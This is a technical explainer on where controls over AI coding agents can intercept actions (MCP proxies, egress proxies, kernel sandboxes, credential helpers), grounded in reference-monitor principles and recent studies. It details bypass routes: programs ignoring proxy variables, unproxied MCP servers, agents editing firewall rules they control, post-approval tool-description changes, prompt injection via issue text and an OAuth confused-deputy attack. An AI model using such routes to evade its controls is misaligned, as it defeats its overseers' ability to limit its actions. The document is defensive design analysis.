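# Interception points for AI agent actions: MCP proxies, egress proxies, PATH interceptors and credential helpers, and what each cannot see

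## How an agent's action reaches its effect, and where a control can stand

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read and change files, run commands and call services over a network. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI do this on a developer's machine, by default with the developer's own permissions. An organisation that wants to limit what an agent does can write instructions for the model, or it can put a separate component between the agent's request and the effect that can read, allow, change or refuse the action. An interception point is a place where such a component can stand.

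A proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP, an open protocol that lets agents call tools offered by separate servers) checks the messages between an agent and its tools. An egress proxy checks outgoing network connections. A PATH interceptor is a program that has the same name as a real shell command and runs in its place. A credential helper gives Git, the version-control program, a password or token when a remote server requires one. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can refuse an operation outright. None of these common interception points covers every route an agent's action can take, so assessing what they achieve has to start with the routes.

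### From model output to effect

A language model on its own changes nothing in the world. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no memory between runs. Effects begin with the harness, the program around the model that turns its output into actions, runs them and returns the results. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes the agent as a program that runs a loop and uses a model in each pass to decide the next steps.

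In such a pass, the model usually produces a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The harness dispatches the call by matching the name to code and running that code. It may run a function inside its own process, as most harnesses do for file edits. It may also start a new process, typically a shell, or send a message to a tool server, which can be a child process on the same machine or a remote machine reached over HTTP.

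The operating system is involved from this point on. A process is a running program with its own memory, and it can reach files, the network and other processes only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Processes can start other processes, which can start more, and the harness and all its descendants form a process tree. If a process in the tree contacts a remote service, the last step happens on someone else's computer. The local kernel handles the connection but cannot observe or control what the service does with the request.

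Real harnesses depart from this chain in several ways. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 distinct paths from harness to effect. A background process can outlive the tool call that started it, and no dispatch check covers its later operations. A harness can hand a job to a scheduler or a container service, which runs it outside the harness's process tree. Some harnesses parse the model's plain text and write files from it without a tool call. Tool servers can also send requests back to the harness.

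### One task, six actions

Suppose, for example, that a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug a user described in an issue on a code-hosting service. The agent takes six actions.

1. It reads the issue through an MCP server. The harness sends a tool call to the server, and the server fetches the text from the hosting service.
2. It edits a source file with a built-in tool. The harness's own process opens the file and writes to it, and no other program starts.
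3. It installs a package. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts a package manager, and the package manager downloads the package and runs an install script that came with it.
4. It runs the tests in a shell. The test runner executes the code in the repository, including what the agent wrote in action 2, and may start further processes.
5. It pushes a branch over HTTPS. Git opens an encrypted connection to the hosting service, obtains a token from a credential helper and uploads the commits.
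6. It opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch, through a command-line client. The client sends an encrypted request to the hosting service's programming interface, with a token from its own store.

Actions 1, 5 and 6 all end at the same hosting service but share little of the route. A component that reads MCP messages receives all of action 1 and nothing of the other two, even though an MCP server could also have opened a pull request. Whether the check applies therefore depends on which tool the model picked.

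In actions 3 and 4, the tool call contains one short command, but the effects come from code that is not in the command, so a check on the command's text cannot determine them. The package author wrote the install script that runs in action 3, and the developer and the model may never have read it. In action 4, the agent may have written the code itself. If it changes a test file in action 2, the command in action 4 stays the same but its effects change.

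### The requirements of a reference monitor

Computer security researchers have long asked what a sound check would have to look like. In 1972 a panel working for the United States Air Force studied computers shared by users with different security clearances. The panel worried about malicious users who had legitimate access and could write and run programs of any kind, because keeping outsiders off the machine would not stop them. An agent with a shell is in much the same position, whatever its intentions.

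The panel's report, by Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, builds its answer on the reference monitor. This is the notion that something validates every reference by a program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user or program may do. Three requirements apply to the hardware and software that implement the notion:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that its subjects can alter protects nothing.
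- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody has grounds for saying that it works in every case.

Under the second of these, Anderson argues, any programs that the mechanism exempts become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. In action 3, a rule that exempts the package manager from a check therefore makes the package manager and every install script it runs part of the security mechanism, and no one can verify them all.

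Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer running GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output. Most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If the supervisor is counted as the mechanism, the mechanism comes to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several penetration exercises had also succeeded against the system, which counted against its resistance to tampering. The argument applies fairly well to agents, since a defender who widens the definition of a control to cover a gap usually makes the control larger and so harder to verify.

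Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the requirement of constant invocation the name most people now use, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They drew two conclusions from it that bear on agents. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

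The same paper recommends fail-safe defaults, meaning that a mechanism should list what it permits and refuse the rest. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because people complain when the mechanism wrongly refuses something, but in normal use nobody notices when a list of prohibitions lets something through by mistake. Agent controls that use an allowlist of permitted destinations or actions follow this advice.

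Complete mediation is harder to achieve for agents than for the programs of the 1970s. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that one action by an agent may trigger effects across tools, agents it delegates to, and external services, so checking the initial call does not cover the later effects. It is also hard to identify who took an action. Action 5 reaches the hosting service with a token, and if the token is the developer's, the service has little to distinguish the agent's push from the developer's.

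It would be unreasonable to expect an interception point to meet every requirement perfectly. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, with a violation being a symptom of potential trouble that calls for careful review. Used the same way, the old requirements give a practical test for any interception point, which is whether any of the six actions can take effect without reaching it, whether the agent's processes can alter it or its rules, and whether a person could examine all of it.

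### What "without the agent's cooperation" means

Vendors and researchers often describe a control as independent of the agent's cooperation, but "the agent" may mean the model or any program that runs on its behalf. A clear description has to distinguish between an instruction that the model may ignore, a setting that programs may ignore, and a barrier that the operating system enforces.

An instruction is text in the model's input, such as a rule in the system prompt that forbids pushing to the main branch. Li and colleagues find that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. The model may not follow the rule, since a prompt, in the words of Steinder and Franke, "can only request". The rule also shares the model's input with untrusted data, so text in that data can override it. In action 1, for example, a stranger wrote the issue, which may contain its own instructions. And the rule's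 effect cannot be verified, because it depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect. Instructions surely still make unwanted actions rarer.

A setting is a piece of configuration that steers programs through the control. An environment variable can name a proxy for network connections, the shell's search path determines which of two programs with the same name runs, and Git's configuration names the credential helper. Unlike an instruction, a setting doesn't depend on the model agreeing to it or knowing about it, but it works only if the programs use it. Many network programs read the proxy variable, but many others don't and connect directly. In action 3, the package manager may use the variable while the install script it runs does not.

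A barrier is a restriction that the kernel applies to a process whatever the process does. Examples are a firewall rule that drops every outgoing connection except those to the proxy, and a file permission that keeps the agent's user account from reading a secret. A barrier is only as strong as the limits on who can remove it. Li and colleagues stress that the model's output runs, by default, with the full authority of the user who started the agent, so the agent could change any rule that this user can change.

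Settings and barriers work best together. If a proxy variable is the only control, a program that ignores it gets past the check. With the firewall rule also in place, the same program fails to connect. Toyoda and colleagues call an action *checked* if it crosses a point where the control evaluates it, *bypassed* if it takes effect without crossing one, and *prevented* if some mechanism outside the policy blocks it. The firewall turns a bypass into a prevention rather than a check, because it blocks the connection without anyone evaluating whether it should be allowed. Legitimate programs that ignore the variable therefore fail too.

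Permission checks inside the harness do not fit fully under any of the three headings. They are code, so the model cannot disregard them as it can an instruction, and Li and colleagues grade hooks on tool calls as non-bypassable and tamper-proof. That grade is generous without their own qualification that a check outside the model is non-bypassable only for the path it covers. In the three coding agents they tested, path checks sat in individual tools rather than around the whole process, so in the most permissive mode another tool could still carry out an action that one tool had refused.

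### What a control learns at each position

A check in the kernel gives the best coverage, but fewer of the facts needed for a decision are available there than at earlier points. Toyoda and colleagues illustrate this with the reading of one file, /data/r.txt. A check in the harness receives the tool's name, the path as an argument and the call's place in the session. An MCP proxy receives the tool's name and the path in the request body, along with the transport headers. A check in the kernel receives a system call that opens /data/r.txt, along with the process IDs of the caller and its parent. The kernel's record does not identify the tool or session behind the call, and it also contains events from programs unrelated to the agent.

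Some rules can be applied without this missing context. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controls of this kind, distinguishes actions that are forbidden in every context from actions whose acceptability depends on context. A control can block connections to a known malicious domain without any knowledge of the task. Deleting database records, however, looks dangerous in isolation but is right if the user asked the agent to clean up test data. Harm can also come from a sequence of permitted actions, as when an agent with permission to read customer records and send email commits a breach by doing one after the other. Errico concludes that monitoring in the kernel cannot handle context-dependent decisions on its own and should serve as a backstop.

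A check inside the agent's runtime has the most context, because it can use the user's original request, the conversation so far and, in some frameworks, the model's written reasoning. Errico rates the risk of bypass as higher there than at a proxy, because faulty or malicious code can invoke a tool without going through the check. A protocol proxy is harder to avoid if the network forces all tool traffic through it. However, it does not receive the user's request unless someone passes it along, and it does not cover file access, shell commands or direct web requests. These conclusions come from design analysis, not measurement, but they agree with the paths that Toyoda and colleagues derived independently.

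*Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor at the boundary of an isolated system, states that a monitor where the harness dispatches tools covers only the actions that the agent declares. A monitor at the system boundary covers every channel, provided that the isolation leaves no other way out, but it can only approximate where data came from and cannot specify in advance what the user intends. If it must either allow or block each action, it will err by refusing legitimate work or by letting attacks through. In action 6, for example, a kernel check detects that a process has connected to the hosting service, which happens whether the client is opening a pull request or deleting the repository.

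Carrying context down to the lower position can soften this trade-off. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that pauses the system calls a tool makes while it runs. If no preset profile covers a system call, a language model judges whether it is necessary and safe, given the task and the tool call. In action 3, this could block a single suspicious file access by an install script while letting the installation continue, a finer decision than either a command check or a bare kernel rule could make.

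A language model falls short of the older requirements. Nobody can verify it by analysis and exhaustive tests, and its input includes text that the agent controls, as Li and colleagues observe of monitors that are themselves models. *AgentBouncer* also stores its decisions for the rest of the run and can extend a permission from one resource to everything beneath a common ancestor, such as a directory. This avoids many slow judgements, but it is the kind of remembered authority that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to regard with suspicion.

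## MCP proxies: checking tool calls in transit

An MCP proxy sits between the harness and the tool servers. It acts as a server to the harness and as a client to the tool servers, and it can read, change or refuse any message between them. Only the first of the six example actions, reading the issue, goes through the proxy, which receives the tool name and arguments as labelled fields before the tool runs.

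The exact fields depend on the revision of the protocol. The current revision, 2026-07-28, made breaking changes that matter to proxies. It replaced a stateful protocol, in which both sides could send requests, with a stateless one in which the client sends requests and the server answers them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project's roadmap, updated on 16 November, sets a target of 30 March 2027 for the next release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). On the day of the 2026-07-28 release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still rolling out across Claude products. Deprecated features will also keep working for at least twelve months, so a proxy in use today will probably have to handle older messages as well.

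### The messages and the proxy's way in

Every MCP message is a JSON-RPC object, which is structured text with a few fixed fields. A request has an identifier, a method such as `tools/call`, and parameters. The response repeats the identifier and contains a result or an error. A notification has no identifier and gets no response.

The protocol has two standard transports. A local server runs as a child process of the harness, which writes messages to the server's standard input, one per line, and reads the replies from its standard output. A remote server has a single HTTP address. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client sends each message to that address as a separate POST request, and the server replies with one JSON object or a stream of events that ends with the response.

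In earlier revisions of MCP, the client and server began with a handshake in which each listed its capabilities, and later messages relied on that exchange. According to the change log from Model Context Protocol (2026), both the handshake and the session that followed it have been removed. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A client can call `server/discover` to learn the server's capabilities beforehand, but it doesn't have to. A proxy that still required a handshake would reject valid requests.

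The client calls `tools/list` to find out which tools exist. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the arguments and their types (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The harness gives these definitions to the model. When the model picks a tool, the harness sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and adds the result to the model's input.

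The operator inserts a proxy by editing the harness's configuration. For a local server, the operator replaces the command that starts the server with one that starts the proxy. The proxy then launches the real server as a child process and relays messages in both directions. For a remote server, the operator replaces the server's address with the proxy's, and the proxy opens its own connection to the server. The harness's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, so the proxy can read the messages without extra setup to decrypt them.

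One proxy often sits in front of several servers. Tool names are unique only within a server, so two servers may both offer a tool named `search`, and a rule that uses the bare name could apply to the wrong tool. The specification recommends adding a prefix for each server. It advises against using a server's self-reported name as the prefix, because two servers can report the same name.

### One call, one rule, three outcomes

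Suppose that the agent in action 6 opens the pull request with an MCP tool instead of the command-line client. If the server is remote, the proxy would receive a request like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_pull_request
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
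  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_pull_request",
    "arguments": {
      "repository": "acme/billing",
      "head": "fix-rounding",
      "base": "main",
      "title": "Fix rounding error in invoices"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "example-harness", "version": "1.0" },
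      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

Suppose also that the organisation lets agents open pull requests in `acme/billing`, wants a maintainer to approve any that target `main`, and forbids them elsewhere. The rule tests two arguments:

| `repository` | `base` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `acme/billing` | any branch except `main` | Allow: the proxy forwards the call and relays the result |
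| `acme/billing` | `main` | Hold: the proxy waits for a maintainer |
| anything else | any branch | Deny: the server never receives the call |

The call above targets `main`, so the proxy holds it.

When the proxy denies a call, it can send the harness either a protocol error or an ordinary result marked as a tool failure. Clients don't have to show protocol errors to the model, but they should show tool failures so that the model can correct itself. Explaining the denial helps a model that made an honest mistake, but it may also lead the model to try the command-line client, whose requests don't pass through the proxy.

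Holding a call for approval is harder. The proxy can leave the request open while the maintainer decides on a separate approval page, but the protocol treats a closed response stream as a cancellation. If the harness stops waiting, it must resend the call under a new identifier, so the proxy should tie the approval to the call's content rather than its identifier. The protocol also lets the proxy return an interim `input_required` result with a question for the user, after which the harness repeats the call with the answer attached. The proxy could not use this method in the example because the client declares no capabilities. The method also relies on the harness to carry the approval, which makes it weak if the agent can alter the harness.

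Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, describes a careful version of the second method. The interim result includes a string of state that the harness must return unchanged. Cryptographic protection ties the string to the caller, the tool, a digest of the request, an expiry time and a single-use number. On the retry, the runtime uses up the number before any effect occurs and checks the caller's permissions again, so it blocks the call if someone has withdrawn permission in the meantime. Liu concedes that the string cannot establish that a person reviewed the action.

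Errico distinguishes a request for stronger authorisation from a deferral, in which the available facts don't support a decision either way. A deferral might apply, for example, when an agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window. Errico also warns that agents can make hundreds of calls a minute and that overloaded reviewers start approving calls without reading them. Rules should therefore hold only a few calls for review.

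A proxy could apply some rules using only the headers, but rules on arguments should be checked against the body. The headers repeat the method and the tool's name, and a server may mark individual arguments to be copied into further headers, but as the Agentic AI Foundation observes, these are the arguments that the server chose to publish. In the specification's example of a tool that runs database queries, the region is in a header but the query is only in the body. Headers and body can also disagree. A server that processes the body must reject such a request, but if it skips this check, a proxy that relied on the header will have evaluated a different call from the one that runs. Local servers, which use standard input and output, get no headers.

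A rule that checks a tool call's arguments is sound only if the proxy and the server interpret the text of those arguments in the same way. Liu's runtime resolves the resource that the tool would actually reach and ignores the caller's description of it. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway for MCP calls inside an operating-system kernel. It leaves out of scope the related problem that a path may come to refer to something else after the check but before the tool uses it.

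### Hiding tools, counting calls and redacting results

To hide a tool, the proxy removes its definition from the `tools/list` response, so the model never receives it. The proxy must also refuse calls to the hidden tool, because the harness may still hold an older list. Each response now carries a lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, during which the client may reuse it. The list may differ between callers with different permissions, but it must not change as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. This rules out hiding every tool that can send data once the agent has read untrusted text. The proxy would have to leave those tools on the list and refuse calls to them.

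A proxy can't enforce a per-task limit on tool calls from the messages alone, because the protocol has no sessions and clients may mix unrelated tasks on one connection. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) adds that the client's name and version are self-reported and should not be relied on for security decisions. Over HTTP, the proxy can count calls by the credential it has verified. With a local server, it can count them by its own process, although several conversations may share that process.

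A proxy redacts a result after the tool has run, so it can keep a secret from the model but cannot undo the call. Results can contain text, images, audio, links to resources, embedded resources and a separate field of structured data. Servers that return structured data should repeat it as text for older clients, so a proxy that strips a token from one copy may leave it in the other. If a result links to a resource, the harness fetches the content in a later message, so any redaction of that content has to happen then. If the tool has an output schema, the redacted result must still match it, or the harness may reject the result.

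### The facts missing from a tool call

The pull-request call gives the proxy a method, a tool name, four arguments, an identifier, a protocol version and some details about the client. A call to a remote server would usually include a credential too, and possibly a trace identifier that links it to other records. Several facts that a human reviewer would want are absent:

- The user's request is missing, so the developer may have asked for a pull request or only for an explanation of the bug.
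- The message contains none of the model's reasons. The title may have come from the developer or from the stranger who wrote the issue.
- The agent's earlier work is missing as well. It edited the files and pushed the branch `fix-rounding` by other routes, so the proxy has no record of what the branch contains.
- The call does not determine what the server does next. `create_pull_request` is a label, and the code behind it may do more than that or something else.

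A harness could supply some of this in the `_meta` field, which accepts additional entries. The proxy would then rely on the harness for accurate information, which is acceptable if only the model is untrusted.

### Actions that never reach the proxy

For a coding agent, the proxy's largest gap is built-in tools, which actions 2 to 5 use without producing any MCP message. Most of what a coding agent does to a developer's machine involves no MCP tools. Son argues that the protocol is the right place for control because every tool invocation uses the same method, whichever framework made it, but that is true only of MCP tools. An operator can switch off the built-in tools and offer substitutes through an MCP server. The proxy would then receive file edits in full and shell commands as text, though what a command's code will do would still be uncertain.

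Agents can also reach servers that the operator never placed behind the proxy. The proxy is a setting in the sense of the previous section, so if a user, a project's configuration file or the agent itself adds a server directly, that server's messages bypass the proxy. A remote service can prevent this by accepting only credentials that the proxy holds. For other servers, the operator needs network limits, which are covered under egress proxies.

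The proxy also cannot see what a server does after it receives a call. In action 1, the request for the issue and the returned text pass through the proxy, but the server contacts the hosting service over its own connection. If the server also sent a copy of the text elsewhere, the same two messages would pass through the proxy. A local server normally runs with the developer's permissions, so it can also read files that no tool call mentions.

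The current revision deprecates sampling, a feature that let a server that needed a language model send its prompt through the proxy to the harness. It advises developers to have their servers call a model provider directly instead. Prompts sent this way also bypass the proxy.

### Messages that a proxy may relay unchecked

Policies for MCP proxies tend to consist of rules about tools, but tools are only part of the protocol. A client can also read a resource, such as a project's configuration file, with `resources/read`, and fetch a prepared prompt with `prompts/get`. A proxy that evaluates only `tools/call` could refuse a file-reading tool and then relay a resource request for the same file. It could also miss parts of long-running work. An official extension lets a server answer a call with a task handle. The client then polls for the outcome with `tasks/get` and supplies further input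 with `tasks/update`, so neither the outcome nor the later input appears in the original exchange. It is safer for the proxy to refuse any method the operator has not written a rule for, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice on defaults.

Servers can also ask the harness for a list of directories, a completion from the model, or an answer from the user. In older revisions, the server sent these as separate requests, so a proxy had to check both directions. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) now requires servers to put them inside the result of a call in progress, and the client repeats the call with the answers. According to the release candidate notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this improves traceability because every question to the user can be traced to something the user or the agent started.

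That is an improvement, but it also puts sensitive data in a new place. If a server's form asks for a password, the answer travels in a field named `inputResponses`, next to the `arguments` that the policy tests. The repeated call may also include the server's state string, which clients must pass along without interpreting. A proxy can log the string or limit its length but generally cannot judge its contents. In another variant, the server sends the user to a web page, and the whole interaction takes place outside MCP.

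A proxy can also let through a harmful sequence of calls that are each permitted. For example, an agent might read a private issue and then comment on a public repository. The proxy could record the first call and apply stricter rules to the second, an approach also used by the kernel rules over event history discussed later. But the proxy can record only MCP traffic, so if the agent read the private text with a built-in file tool, the proxy would have no record of it when checking the comment.

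### Tool descriptions that change after approval

The model reads tool descriptions to choose between tools, so a hostile description can steer it. The protocol allows a server's tool list to change, so a server could return different definitions a month after an organisation reviewed and approved its tools. A server that has declared support for change notices should send one when the list changes, but only clients that have opened a stream for these notices receive it, and a malicious server can send none.

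A proxy can detect the change without a notice. It stores a fingerprint of each approved definition, a short value computed from the text, and recomputes it whenever a `tools/list` response passes. If the values differ, the proxy withholds the tool until someone has reviewed it. The fingerprint needs to cover the tool's name, description, schemas and annotations. Schemas can refer to a definition at an outside address, where the text could change without changing the fingerprint. The specification forbids clients from fetching such references automatically, and a cautious proxy could reject any tool that contains one.

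Fingerprints have a more basic limit. They cover a tool's definition but not the server's code, so a server can change its behaviour completely while the definition stays the same. Hostile instructions can also arrive in a tool's result, which has no approved version to compare against. Annotations, such as a note that a tool only reads data, are unreliable from the start, and the specification tells clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. A rule that allows every tool marked read-only lets whoever wrote the server decide which tools are allowed.

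### The confused deputy

Proxies often hold credentials for the services behind them, and one of the protocol's security rules encourages this. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids a server from accepting tokens that were not issued for it. Accepting such a token and passing it on weakens checks that depend on the token's intended recipient, and makes the record of who made the request less clear. Since a proxy acts as a server to the harness, it should receive one token from each client and use a separate token for each service.

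This arrangement can produce a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The guidance works through a case involving OAuth, the standard by which a user grants a program limited access to an account elsewhere. The proxy connects its clients to an outside service, and the attack needs four conditions together:

- The proxy uses the same client identifier with the outside service, whichever client is asking.
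- Clients can register themselves with the proxy.
- The outside service records the user's consent in a browser cookie.
- The proxy does not ask the user for separate consent for each client.

A user approves the proxy once, on behalf of a legitimate client. An attacker then registers another client and persuades the user to open an authorisation link for it. The outside service finds the cookie that records the user's consent to the proxy, so it skips the consent screen. The proxy then issues an authorisation code to the attacker's client, which can now act as the user even though no component checked whether the user had consented to that client.

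The proxy can prevent this by asking each user to consent to each client before sending the user to the outside service, and by recording that consent. The guidance also requires the return address in the request to exactly match the one the client registered. The proxy must use a single-use value to link the user's return to the request they approved, and may set that value only after they approve it.

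The same confusion can arise after login. The protocol has no sessions, so a server identifies something like a shopping basket by a handle, which the client sends as an ordinary argument. Under the guidance, servers should tie each handle to the authenticated user. If a proxy uses a single account for all its clients, the server would tie every handle to that account, and one client could use another's handle unless the proxy itself kept them separate.

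A proxy also has the security risks of an MCP client. During login, a client fetches addresses that the remote server supplies, and a malicious server can supply addresses inside the organisation's own network. The proxy makes these requests itself, perhaps from a machine that can reach more of that network than the developer's laptop can. The guidance recommends blocking private addresses and suggests an egress proxy for clients that run on servers.

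Some of the difficulty arises because the protocol assumes that a person with a browser is present to give consent. According to the project's roadmap, callers are increasingly agents working for absent users, and existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. The project also plans a standard way for agents to use their own identity or one a user has delegated to them.

### Controlled tests of MCP-style runtimes

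Liu tested whether protection depends on a particular architecture or on the checks themselves. The study defines eight invariants, properties that must hold when an action runs, whatever the model has been led to request:

1. A description cannot grant authority.
2. Approval counts only if the caller also has a matching permission.
3. The check applies to the resource that the call will actually reach.
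4. A permission belongs to an identified caller, who may be a legitimate delegate of the owner.
5. A permission covers a stated operation and resource, and it can expire or be withdrawn.
6. An explicit transfer of data requires a check of both source and destination.
7. Each refusal leaves a record tied to that attempt.
8. Protocol details and approvals must be valid for the current request, and an approval works only once.

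Liu built two systems that enforce all eight. One, HCP, is a single runtime that manages permissions, data and tasks together. The other, a gateway with a separate service that checks an access list, is closer to an ordinary MCP proxy and shares no policy or runtime code with HCP. A script issued the requests, so the results did not depend on how susceptible a model was to the attacks. Liu scored every system the same way, by checking for effects such as a write to a forbidden target. Both systems blocked all 18 attacks and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. Liu also tested 16 variants with individual checks disabled to isolate what each check contributed.

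The equal scores are fair evidence that a gateway can enforce these properties as well as an integrated runtime can. They are much weaker evidence about attacks in general, because Liu chose the invariants, wrote the cases that violate them and built both systems to satisfy them. The tests also assume that the caller's identity is correct and that the code connecting the runtime to each tool is trustworthy. They do not cover file or network access that bypasses the controlled entry points.

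Another study used live models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, travel, banking and messaging services. Without controls, a DeepSeek model achieved four of the attacker's goals. Both controllers blocked every attacker call. Strict permissions could do this just by refusing calls with an unexpected format, so Liu replayed 3,299 calls offline to check. Of the writes the controllers had refused, 97% differed from the permitted action in substance, and ignoring differences in format and letter case changed none of 241 decisions. However, the permissions came from reference solutions, which an operator writing rules for open-ended work would not have.

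Liu's data-leak tests, which covered 132 conditions with third-party MCP servers, show that permissions on individual calls can miss harmful sequences. These permissions stopped writes that nobody had granted, but they could not stop the agent from sending a secret it had already read as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination. Limits on a whole session stopped such leaks, but only by refusing unrelated work too. Giving the agent a handle in place of the sensitive text worked better. The agent could pass the handle to a permitted tool without receiving the contents, which blocked every tested leak through a handle while unrelated work continued. This protection fails if the agent can get the text another way, as a coding agent with access to the same files usually can.

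The checks cost little time. HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to a typical file copy.

Son's gateway removes the routes around a proxy. It runs in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system, and agents run above it in a sandbox that has no direct system calls. Each MCP call passes six checks: the form of the message, the agent's level of trust, a rate limit, a search for known attack phrases, a judgement by a language model, and a set of twelve policy rules. For the language model check, the system runs the model once and compares the scores it assigns to "Safe" and "Dangerous". This takes 358 milliseconds with one of the models tested, while the other five checks and the audit record together take about 11 microseconds.

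The gateway's performance depends mostly on the slow check, which uses a language model. On 37 dangerous and 64 harmless prompts, the full gateway reached an F1 score of 0.789, which fell to 0.357 without the language model. F1 combines the share of dangerous prompts caught with the share of alarms that were justified, and its maximum is 1. Rules on form and known phrases evidently miss a good deal, but even the full gateway made a fair number of errors.

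Son also counted the paths from an agent to the system. An earlier version of the paper claimed 123 paths, all covered. The revised count is 59, including six system calls that reach resources without going through the gateway. These calls are outside the sandbox's own interface, where every function with side effects does go through the gateway. The coverage therefore comes from the sandbox, and putting the same gateway in front of an ordinary coding agent would not reproduce it. Moving the check into the kernel also makes the trusted part very large. The Anima OS kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, close to the size at which Anderson judged a mechanism far too big to verify, and that figure excludes the language model.

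## Egress proxies: making all network traffic pass through

An egress proxy makes outgoing network connections on behalf of other programs and can refuse to make them. It covers much of what an MCP proxy misses. In the example task, installing the package, pushing the branch and opening the pull request all need network connections but produce no MCP messages. The tests may open connections too. Only the file edit in action 2 doesn't use the network.

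A proxy can check only the connections that reach it, and by default none do. An operator can configure programs to use the proxy, or can force egress, which means setting up the network so that connections that bypass the proxy fail.

### Proxy variables and the programs that read them

Operators usually ask programs to use a proxy by setting environment variables. Every process has an environment, a set of named text values, and normally passes a copy to each process it starts. By convention, `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` hold the address of a proxy for web traffic, `ALL_PROXY` does the same for other connections, and `NO_PROXY` lists destinations that programs should contact directly. To download from a package registry over HTTPS, a program that follows the convention connects to the proxy and sends a short `CONNECT` request with the registry's name and port, without first looking up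 the registry's address. If the proxy accepts the request, it opens a connection to the registry and copies the encrypted bytes in both directions.

The kernel does not apply the proxy variables, so a program without code to read them connects directly. Anthropic lists `curl`, `pip`, `npm` and `git` among the tools that follow the variables. The `fetch()` function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, ignores them unless the operator turns on support, available from version 24. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers also ignore them.

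For example, if the install script in action 3 calls `fetch()`, the proxy logs `npm`'s ordinary download but not the script's own connection. An allowlist that depends on the variables alone is useful for trusted code but a poor defence against hostile code.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is easy to misconfigure. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that one setting gives commands network access, a separate one turns on the proxy, and both are off by default. Commands still have no network access if an operator turns on only the proxy, but if the operator turns on only network access, they can connect directly to anything, unfiltered.

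### Four ways to force egress

On Linux, the operator can take the network away. A network namespace gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, routes and ports. A new one has only a loopback interface, for connections that stay inside it, so its processes cannot reach any other machine. They can still use a Unix domain socket, a channel between processes on the same machine that can appear as a file. The sandbox uses one such socket as the only way out:

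1. A proxy with normal network access runs outside the namespace, behind a Unix socket.
2. The sandbox software creates the namespace, makes the socket available inside it, and starts the agent's command there.
3. A small relay inside the namespace listens on a loopback port and copies everything it receives to the socket.
4. The proxy variables inside the namespace point to that port.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this design for Claude Code's shell sandbox. The same design works for a container that has no network but can use a socket from the host.

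A program that ignores the proxy variables now fails to connect instead of bypassing the check. For example, a database driver that ignores them gets an error such as "Network is unreachable", even if its server is on the allowlist.

On a Mac, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, Apple's framework for restricting what a process may do. A sandboxed command stays on the machine's ordinary network, but by default the kernel refuses every connection except the one to the sandbox proxy. The main difference from Linux is in `localhost`, the name a machine uses for itself. On Linux, each sandboxed command has a private `localhost` and cannot directly reach servers running elsewhere on the machine. On a Mac, a setting lets sandboxed commands connect to `localhost`, but it opens every port there, including those of services outside the sandbox.

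A packet filter tells the kernel to accept, drop or redirect each packet according to its protocol, address and port. The operator can drop everything that isn't addressed to the proxy, in which case programs that ignore the variables fail, or redirect outgoing connections to a transparent proxy, which accepts traffic from programs that aren't configured to use it. Redirection is better for legitimate software that ignores the variables, because the proxy can check the software's connections and let them through.

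Operators usually write network rules in terms of domain names, but a packet filter matches IP addresses. The addresses behind a name can change, so a filter that looks them up only at startup may later block the right server or admit the wrong one. Codex comes with an example container whose firewall works this way. OpenAI calls it a starting point and advises operators who depend on it to add their own protection against changing addresses.

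The filter also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. If the rules are inside a virtual machine where the agent has administrator rights, the agent can change them. A safer design gives the virtual machine no external network interface, only a virtual socket to a proxy on the host. In a cloud service, the operator can put the agent's containers on a private network with no internet gateway and use the provider's firewall to block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy.

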